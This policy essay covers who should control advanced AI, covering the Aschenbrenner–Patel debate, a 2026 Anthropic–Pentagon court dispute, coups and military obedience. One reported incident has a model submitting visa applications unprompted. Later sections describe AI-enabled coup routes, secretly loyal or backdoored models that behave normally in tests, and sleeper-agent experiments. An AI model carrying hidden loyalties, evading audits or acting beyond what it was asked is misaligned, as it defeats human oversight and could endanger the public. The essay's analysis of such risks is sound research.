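The US government paid for the first atomic bombs, so it never had to take them from anyone. Private companies built the leading AI systems, so a government that wants to control superintelligence would have to impose that control on the companies. Aschenbrenner and Patel debated in 2024 whether it should. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in court over a small part of this question.

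### Presidents and chief executives

Patel asked whether Aschenbrenner would still want a government project if China were not close behind. Aschenbrenner said that Russia, Iran and North Korea would still try to steal the technology. But he conceded that there would have been more room for private development if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival. Part of his case for state control therefore rests on foreign rivalry rather than on the faults of companies.

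Patel thought the reason to beat China was to avoid living under an authoritarian system. He saw little point in winning if it meant handing the most important technology to the state, which already had a monopoly on violence. He wanted companies to build AI and sell it widely, so that banks, restaurant chains and start-ups would all have it, much as the benefits of the Industrial Revolution had spread.

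Aschenbrenner did not think private development would spread power that far. The most advanced models would need computers costing a hundred billion dollars or more, so he expected only two or three companies to have them. If one company had a six-month lead, the country would be relying on that company's chief executive to be a "benevolent dictator". If two or three companies were equally advanced, they would race one another, and none would have good enough security to stop foreign spies from stealing its work.

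Patel compared the AI companies to a fertiliser manufacturer, whose factory could have blown up ancient Rome. Private firms also control things as vital as the water supply, and people rely on incentives and a balance of power to restrain them. Aschenbrenner answered that AI might produce a century's worth of new weapons in a few years, and that defenders might not keep up with attackers. Someone could release a thousand synthetic viruses, for example, and each would need its own defence. A company with superintelligence might also be able to overthrow the government, which a fertiliser manufacturer can't do.

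Patel accepted that a company with a year's lead would be frightening, but argued that a president with the same lead would be too. He named Donald Trump, whom he expected to be president in 2025. He concluded that a government project was not obviously better in any version of the future they had discussed.

Much of the disagreement was about whose record to trust. Aschenbrenner pointed to more than 200 years of American checks and balances, and said that the first stress test of an AI company's governance had gone "really badly". He was presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. For a government project, he wanted Congress to approve the funding and confirm its leader, and the courts and the First Amendment to keep working as before. He also wanted allies to have a say, as Britain did under the wartime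 Quebec Agreement, which required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using an atomic bomb. The AI systems would have to follow the constitution.

Patel replied that American institutions had nearly broken several times. He called dictatorship the default state of mankind and thought the United States was a rare exception, so its good record might be weak evidence of how a government with superintelligence would act.

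Neither record is strong evidence. Two hundred years without a dictatorship cannot rule out an annual risk of 1 per cent, and no president in that time could have replaced soldiers and officials with AI. Patel's base rate may overstate the risk, because it includes centuries of kings and many countries that never had an independent court. The OpenAI episode is one event at one company, but it shows that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to use it, which is similar to the worry about generals and presidents.

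Patel also argued that nationalisation is hard to reverse, so the government should wait until it knows how fast AI will advance. Suppose that taking over the companies now is worth 10 if superintelligence is near and −10 if it isn't. Waiting a year would show which is true, but a late takeover would be worth only 7. If p is the chance that superintelligence is near, acting now is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) and waiting is worth 7p, so acting now is better only if p is above 77 per cent. If a late takeover were worth only 1, the threshold would fall to 53 per cent. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on how harmful delay would be, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would be very harmful. He still expected the government to act late and in some chaos, as it had with COVID.

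By the end of their discussion, Aschenbrenner and Patel had fairly similar proposals. Aschenbrenner described a partnership like Operation Warp Speed, in which the government placed large advance orders for COVID vaccines that companies developed. Patel could accept a system in which a company had to speak to the national security adviser before starting its next large training run. They still disagreed about who would give the orders. Aschenbrenner wanted a chain of command because he thought the crisis would move too fast for ordinary regulation, while Patel wanted several companies to stay in charge of their own work.

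Today the government wants things from its citizens, including their capital. Patel asked why people who controlled robot factories and decades of new science would still trade with anyone outside the project. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know and that "that'll be rough". If kings conceded rights mainly to people whose taxes they needed, as Tilly thought, this gap in the argument is larger than Aschenbrenner acknowledged.

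### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts of the Anthropic dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, and the Department of War began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill.

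Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the department used Claude Gov. The department did not seem to mind the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department asked for a new term allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote existing law. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

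The department's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides were arguing more about who had the right to decide than about what the military would do.

On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave them three days to agree, or he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply chain risk is a company too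 dangerous to buy from, and the Defense Production Act is for products the country needs.

Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. But government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to a legal update, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

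### One company and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond before punishing it, and had gone beyond the law they relied on. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but wrote that an empty appeal to national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The officials' risk assessment had assumed that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it could not. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

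The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April, while the country was at war with Iran, it declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military buys AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are at a hearing in May. Their concern is fair, but it applies to every supplier's model.

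The same two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had no reason to doubt that the company meant well, but they thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary and lawful. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that was honest and open about its restrictions.

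The rulings differ partly because they concern different points in time. Lin considered a model that Anthropic had already delivered and could do nothing to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates. Anthropic can still decide what its next model will refuse to do, which gives it real power because models go out of date within months.

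The majority's reading is too broad, because almost any software supplier has the same power. Anthropic made this point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties told the court much the same (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

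On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision on a rehearing had been reported by early December, so the September ruling stands and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still buy it.

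### An independent power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic had misunderstood its position. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that if the comparison were true, the government would have every reason to destroy the company, as it would with a private company that built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he said the options for the United States were that Anthropic accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or that the government destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson added that voters had elected the president but not Amodei. He later said he had been describing how states behave, not endorsing it.

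A think tank allied with Trump has since used Anthropic's warnings about AI against the company in court, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

Noah Smith reached the same conclusion as Thompson by starting from the state's monopoly on force. A person with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop him from destroying a city of his choice. Smith thinks that full private control of the most advanced AI will amount to the same thing or worse. If one company had the only superintelligence, and it obeyed orders, that company's chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth". If several companies had one, their leaders would be warlords, and governments would survive only as their subordinates. Smith thinks AI companies can either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force,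 and he recommends that they submit.

His warlords resemble the feuding nobles of Franconia, and nobody should want those nobles back. But a company can obey the state's laws and still decline to sell it something. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claimed only a right to keep its own product out of two kinds of work, not a right to stop the army from fighting.

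That difference matters less if the military can't do without the product. Suppose any one company has a 30 per cent chance of refusing a use that the government considers essential. With three equally good companies that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 2.7 per cent. Hegseth had other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude by October, about seven months after the dispute broke out. A supplier that the military can replace that quickly can inconvenience it but is hardly a rival power.

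The companies may not decide independently, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If every leading company refused the same uses, the military would face an effective veto, and one company far ahead of the others would have an even stronger one. Thompson and Smith worry about this case, and their argument is much better as a warning about it than as a defence of what the government did in 2026.

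### Ball, Wiblin and Patel in reply

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, agreed with part of the government's complaint. In the post that Smith quotes, he said that it did not sound right for private companies to set military policy through a contract, and that the government had perhaps been unwise to sign one. But he thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and say publicly that the government would not accept such terms. Instead, the government chose a penalty that he said was only for companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball thought the government was threatening to put any firm in the country out of business if it refused the government's terms, and he considered that an attack on private property.

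Ball's alternative, cancelling the contract, would have kept the military under elected control without punishing anyone. It would have worked less well if Anthropic had made the only usable model, because the military would then have had none. Property rights over weapons have also never been absolute, as Smith's example of the tank shows.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) objected to a different step. He thought that Thompson had slipped from calling the government's behaviour predictable to treating it as acceptable. Anyone can predict that a gang will punish a shopkeeper who refuses to pay for protection, but that doesn't entitle the gang to the money. If Thompson was only describing what the government would do, he and Wiblin may not disagree about much.

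Thompson's prediction still matters to a company deciding whether to resist, but so far it looks too strong. Anthropic did not give way, and by late November the government had neither destroyed it nor removed Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and Michael was still calling the company a risk the next day. Thompson could reply that models are not yet powerful enough to test his claim.

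Wiblin also doubted that fear of an independent power had motivated the government. He argued that officials with that fear would have worried about the whole industry, asked Congress for new laws and tried to stop China from stealing the designs. Instead, the government punished one company, Anthropic, and bought from its competitors. According to Wiblin, it also accepted the same conditions for ending a contract from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier.

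Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, made what Wiblin considered the best argument from democracy. Even a simple term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Luckey thinks elected leaders should decide this, not executives. Wiblin accepted this argument as a good reason to choose a more convenient supplier, but thought that forcing people to work on projects they oppose was typical of dictatorships. He also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. The poll makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was defying the public, though it can't settle who has the authority to decide.

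Patel objected to comparing AI with a bomb. In his conversation with Aschenbrenner, he asked what people would do if their country suddenly had 100 million more people like the mathematician John von Neumann. Some might join terrorist groups, but he didn't think anyone would propose nationalising them. He would worry only if one power got them all. He sees AI as a general technology, more like industry than a weapon. Most democracies have kept tanks under state control but left factories to private owners, even though factories also decide wars. In March 2026, he and Ball both joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

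Aschenbrenner replied that people would indeed worry about so many geniuses, just as they worry about the rise of China, and that superintelligence would be far more powerful and arrive much faster. Both may be right. Citizens lose very little from a state monopoly on bombs, because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for one, but they could lose much of AI's benefit if the state monopolised it. Smith makes a similar point about cars, which can kill a crowd but are too useful to control like guns. This is a strong reason not to let the state keep all advanced AI. It does not resolve the worry that one company might become strong enough to defy the state, because no manufacturer of cars or fertiliser has come close to that.

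### Owning, commanding and licensing

Government control of AI may mean any of three arrangements, and the monopoly of force is a better argument for some than for others.

| Arrangement | What the state does | What its defenders need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Decides when and how anyone uses AI as a weapon | Only public authorities should direct armed force |
| Licensing | Lets companies build advanced AI if they accept inspections and limits | An unsupervised company could defy the state or help others do great harm |
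| Ownership | Owns the most powerful systems and the computers that run them | No licence could keep a company subordinate |

The argument for a state monopoly most directly supports state command, because under command no company could attack anyone on its own initiative. Aschenbrenner asked Patel whether Amodei would launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centres himself. Patel answered that the head of Microsoft could already have his engineers break into the president's computer, and Aschenbrenner replied that the government would shut them down. I think this exchange supports Patel's position more than Aschenbrenner's, because the government can stop Microsoft without owning it.

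A state's monopoly on force does not entitle it to every product on any terms. An engineer who refuses to work for the army leaves that monopoly intact. A legislature may still require companies to supply what the army needs, as the Defense Production Act allows in some cases, but the justification is military need, which applies equally to ordinary supplies such as boots.

Smith's fear of warlords is mainly a reason for licensing. A state that must stay stronger than any company has to know what the companies are building and be able to stop them. His other main example, an angry teenager who tricks an AI agent into designing a deadly virus and ordering it from a laboratory, also supports licensing. Rules on what companies may sell, and to whom, might stop the teenager, whereas command over the army would not. Federal testing of advanced models was still voluntary in November 2026, but the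 government has used narrower controls. In June it took export-control action against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict who abroad may receive a product but leave its maker as the owner, so they are closer to licensing than to nationalisation. American nuclear law also moved towards licensing when Congress let companies own reactors under licence.

The case for ownership also depends on the claim that a company could escape any licence before officials noticed. If a company could go from obeying the law to being able to defy it in a month, inspectors who came every three months would miss that month two times in three. Inspectors who worked at the company every day would have a much better chance of noticing in time. They might still fail to understand what they saw, but so might the managers of a government laboratory. Ownership would also put the systems directly under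 the president, the danger that Patel raised in 2024 and that the monopoly argument doesn't address.

A serious weakness of licensing is that an official who could withdraw a licence at will could punish any AI company for criticising the government, and the others would learn to keep quiet. In the Anthropic dispute, Lin found that officials had used a power meant for national security to punish the company for criticising them. The usual protection is to write the conditions into law and let the company answer before it loses the licence. Hegseth gave Anthropic no such hearing. According to the company's petition, the D.C. Circuit majority called the missing steps harmless because they would not have changed his decision. If courts apply that rule to AI licences, officials who have already made up their minds will have little reason to hear the company first.

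## Why armed states obey their courts, and what automation would change

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to stop a strike. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this, and he gave the mills back the same day. Truman commanded more than three million soldiers, while the Court had a few police to guard its building. But to defy the ruling he would have needed managers to keep running the mills, officers to protect them and a Congress willing to leave him in office.

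Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that people like these can restrain a ruler only if they agree on what counts as going too far, because anyone who resists alone will lose. A court ruling gives them a shared answer. If judges have declared an order unlawful, a general who refuses it has more reason to expect other generals to refuse it too. Truman may simply have believed that presidents should obey the law. A ruler who doesn't believe this still has to think about how many people he needs and whether they would keep working for him.

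### Soldiers who may refuse

East German border guards usually obeyed orders. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, and when guards shot dead a 20-year-old, Chris Gueffroy, in February 1989, their superiors gave them a bonus. On 9 November that year, a party spokesman announced by mistake that East Germans could travel to the West immediately, and thousands of them went to the crossing at Bornholmer Strasse. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control there, kept telephoning his superiors but got no useful orders. At about 11.30 that night he opened the barrier. Nobody had told him to shoot, but he had armed men with him.

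By November the guards had good reason to doubt that the regime would last. A month earlier, about 70,000 people had marched through Leipzig past some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, who did not fire. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

One commander's refusal did not stop the army's crackdown in Beijing that June. Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and other officers led the army into the city, where it killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands.

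Refusal can also be rare when it carries little risk. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told about 500 men that they were going to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and that older men who did not feel up to it could step out. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the men's later testimony in *Ordinary Men* (1992), found that about a dozen did. The battalion killed around 1,500 people that day, although Browning thought 10 to 20 per cent of the men in the firing squads found some way to stop. Soldiers' consciences may therefore do little to stop a government that wants to murder a defenceless minority. Soldiers are more likely to refuse when the crowd is large, they have relatives in it and nobody knows which side will win.

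### Officers who must agree

A ruler who wants to stay in power illegally, or a general who wants to replace him, also needs other officers to go along. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, which they defined as open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. In 227 of them, just under half, the plotters held power for at least seven days, which the study counted as success.

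Plotters choose when to strike, so this is a high rate of failure. Most officers want to end up on the winning side, so each has to guess what the others will do. In February 1981, about 200 Spanish civil guards took parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos then appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution. Officers knew that the others had heard him too, and by the next day the coup had collapsed.

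South Korea had a similar escape in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many moved slowly, and some officers avoided carrying out their orders. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

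Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If machines could replace all but three, that chance would rise to about 86 per cent. Real plotters recruit people they trust, so the chances are not independent, but a smaller plot is still easier to keep secret.

Rulers can also make an officer corps more obedient without AI, by choosing who serves in it. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* mentions that Pete Hegseth has said he will cut the number of American generals and admirals by 20 per cent. He may only want to save money, but whoever chooses which officers leave could remove those most likely to refuse an order.

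### Taxes, labour and mass armies

The number of soldiers a government needs depends partly on technology. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that armies grew in the nineteenth century mainly because railways could move and supply far more men. In the late twentieth century, governments could deliver explosives accurately from a distance, and huge armies became less useful. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 per cent of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or less than 0.4 per cent.

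Governments that needed millions of soldiers often gave something in return. In 1918, Britain extended the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. The top rate of American income tax rose from 15 per cent in 1916 to 77 per cent in 1918, as people who were sending their sons to war demanded that the rich pay for it. But Hitler and Stalin also had mass armies. A government's need for its people gives them power only if they can refuse to fight or work, and a regime that shoots deserters and strikers can make refusing very difficult.

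The same is true of taxes. About 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2024 came from personal income tax and payroll taxes, and most of that was tax on wages. Suppose a government's crackdown led people to work a fifth less. If 84 per cent of its revenue depended on their work, the government would lose about 17 per cent of its revenue. If AI did most of the work and only 10 per cent of revenue still depended on people, the government would lose 2 per cent.

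### An army without a Petrov

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. His superiors would decide whether to fire back, and they would have had only minutes to act on his report. He told them it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket launches.

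If a program had passed every satellite warning to the leadership, nobody would have asked why America would start a war with only five missiles. A better program could have waited for the radar, and another officer might have reported an attack. Petrov thought his civilian training had helped. One lucky night is poor evidence that people are generally better judges than machines, but it shows that a person can notice something a system's designers failed to plan for.

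Automation would also change how refusals happen. If each of 500 soldiers has a 2 per cent chance of refusing to shoot, about ten will probably refuse, and the others will see them do it. Five hundred drones running the same model are likely to all act the same way. If the model's makers have trained it well, all 500 may refuse, which would have saved the people of Józefów, but if its makers or its commander have trained it to obey, perhaps none will. The result depends on decisions a few people made about the model long before the order to shoot.

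Governments are already paying for parts of such an army. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration's defence budget request for 2027 included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Most of today's drones still need people to build, maintain and direct them, so armies still depend on soldiers, although drones have made some soldiers' work easier to do without.

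### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that could let a small group stage a coup with little help. Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, is also interviewed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which opens with the question of how people stage coups without AI.

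A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He could do this without announcing a coup. He could say that the armed forces need systems that follow the chain of command, which sounds reasonable, and leave out any requirement that orders be lawful. He would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stood by.

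Someone at an AI company, perhaps its chief executive, could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped to train later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. The military might install thousands of copies without knowing whom they served.

**Exclusive access.** For some months, the head of a company or a government project could have a much more capable model than anyone else. He could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers. The model could do the work of a very large expert staff, without the risk that someone would resign or talk to a journalist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and chip-making across democratic countries. This would make exclusive access less likely,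 but more people could then misuse the models.

Experiments support part of the argument about hidden loyalties. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not inspect the model's internal workings or training data, failed. A hidden loyalty may therefore be detectable if investigators have enough access. However, neither experiment involved a model capable of planning a coup, and an able plotter would hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers setting a test.

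Davidson and his co-authors also have no example of an AI-enabled coup to study. Armies buy from several suppliers, test equipment for years and keep old systems in service, all of which would slow a plotter down. People who noticed an attempted coup could use their own AI to oppose it. The argument is much stronger if one model does most of the army's work, or if one group gets far ahead, than if the army buys a few drones from each of ten companies.

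### States that no longer need their people

Citizens can lose their power without anyone planning a coup. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending, votes and military service. Companies and governments will replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better, and each replacement may be sensible on its own. But a government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them.

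The change could also reinforce itself. Companies that earn their money from AI would have more to spend on lobbying for rules that favour it. Citizens with less income and fewer useful skills would find it harder to oppose those rules. Citizens might keep voting for years while officials relied more and more on AI to decide which choices to put to a vote.

Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because they can pay soldiers and officials without taxing many workers. Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states were 50 per cent more likely to have autocratic rulers than countries without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect, so the link may reflect other differences between oil states and the rest. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Its voters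 could decide how to spend the oil money before any ruler could use it to avoid answering to them, and voters elsewhere could try to do the same with taxes on AI.

This is a fair reply to Kulveit and his co-authors, but even Norway's government needs teachers, nurses, engineers and soldiers. A government that needed none of them would depend on its people less than any oil state has, so the comparison probably understates the danger.

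### The price of watching everyone

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 in a country of some 16 million people, roughly one for every 180. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million. Employing them at $100,000 each would cost $190 billion a year, and some of them might reveal what they were doing.

In March 2026, Patel estimated how much it would cost to have AI watch the country instead. He assumed that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, and a million tokens cost $0.10. One frame every ten seconds is 3,153,600 frames a year, so the annual cost is

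100,000,000 × 3,153,600 × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $31.5 billion

Patel rounded this to $30 billion, about two-thirds of what the administration requested for government-owned AI infrastructure. The estimate is the product of four assumptions, so a tenfold error in any one changes it tenfold.

| Assumption changed | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
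| One frame a minute | $5.3 billion |
| A simple filter discards the 90% of frames in which nothing moves | $3.2 billion |
| Tokens cost $1 per million | $315 billion |
| The government can reach only 10 million cameras | $3.2 billion |

The number of cameras is the most doubtful figure. Most belong to shops, offices and householders, and many don't send their footage anywhere the government could collect it. Connecting them would cost money and require either new laws or heavy pressure on their owners. The estimate also leaves out storage and the cost of having the model describe the footage in writing. But the price of tokens is likely to fall. If it fell tenfold each year, the basic estimate would drop to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

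Surveillance also helps a ruler only if he can act on what he learns. In 1989 the Stasi knew a great deal about the protests in Leipzig, but the government could not find enough people willing to stop them. Cheap surveillance would be most dangerous in a country that had also automated its police. Such a government might not mind mistakes much. A system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 people each day would flag about 340,000 innocent Americans daily. A court would find that intolerable, but it might help a ruler who wanted everyone to be nervous.

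### Machines that refuse

To address these dangers, Aschenbrenner proposes building AI systems that follow the constitution and refuse unlawful orders, as a good general would. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors developed a similar idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that would do anything for their users, legal or not. The threat of prison may deter a human official from breaking the law for his boss, but it has no effect on software. *Law-Following AI* therefore argues that developers should train AI agents to refuse illegal acts, especially agents that work for governments. It also argues that the law could give such agents duties without giving them rights.

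A machine that reliably refused to shoot protesters would be much better than the average member of the battalion at Józefów, and neither the prospect of promotion nor the threat of a court martial would sway it. But it would be hard to decide which law it should follow. In March 1933, the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, so a careful system might have judged the vote invalid, but one that relied on the official record would have started helping Hitler the next day. A ruler who has replaced the judges, as Bukele's party did in El Salvador, can also get a court to rule that almost anything is lawful.

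Anthropic tries to deal with this in its published rules for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026, by going beyond legality. The rules tell Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compare this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power fairly, whether elections, courts and a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from facilitating persecution or mass surveillance.

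Each company writes its own rules and can change them. Anthropic says that its document covers its general models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, so a reader of the public rules can't be sure what a military version would refuse to do. Publishing the rules lets outsiders complain if a company weakens one, but this doesn't help much if the important changes are in a classified contract.

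A company that can train a model to refuse a coup can also train it to refuse lawful orders the company dislikes. This was part of the government's complaint in the Anthropic dispute. If elected officials can retrain the model, they can remove that refusal to join a coup, and if they can't, the company has some power over the army. Whoever makes the final decision about what the machines refuse would be close to Hobbes's idea of a sovereign.

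Models also do things nobody asked for. In October 2026, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This seems to have done little harm, but it is a reason not to rely on training alone.

### Who can change the rules

O'Keefe's approach would be safer if several people had to consent to any change to a military model. For example, engineers could design the army's computers to run software only if the Defense Department, a court and a committee of Congress had each approved it with their own digital key. A president could still bypass the system by appointing all the key holders, replacing the computers or changing the law that requires the keys.

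Recent disputes between Congress and the president show how much this depends on the people involved. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has denied Congress's authority to impose some of the limits in last year's defence law and flatly refused to follow other instructions. Congress has no police force to make the administration comply. It can refuse money, hold hearings or impeach officials, but these all take time.

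People would have little time to respond if AI sped up research as much as Aschenbrenner expects. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through a century of ordinary progress while awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's designation about seven months after Hegseth announced it. At ten times the usual pace, that delay would be like waiting almost six years for a judgment on technology that was no longer in use. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people need to agree on some things, such as how to share power, before the acceleration begins.

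Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties and check that a model still follows its published rules. The experiment with the four teams suggests that they would need much more access than ordinary customers have. They would also have to examine the versions that governments use and check again after every update, since a little more training can add a hidden loyalty to a clean model. Auditors may be slow to report a chief executive whose company can dismiss them, or a president who can do the same, so auditors who answer to different bodies would be safer than several who answer to one.

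### What the White House Accord requires

The main new American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
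- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.

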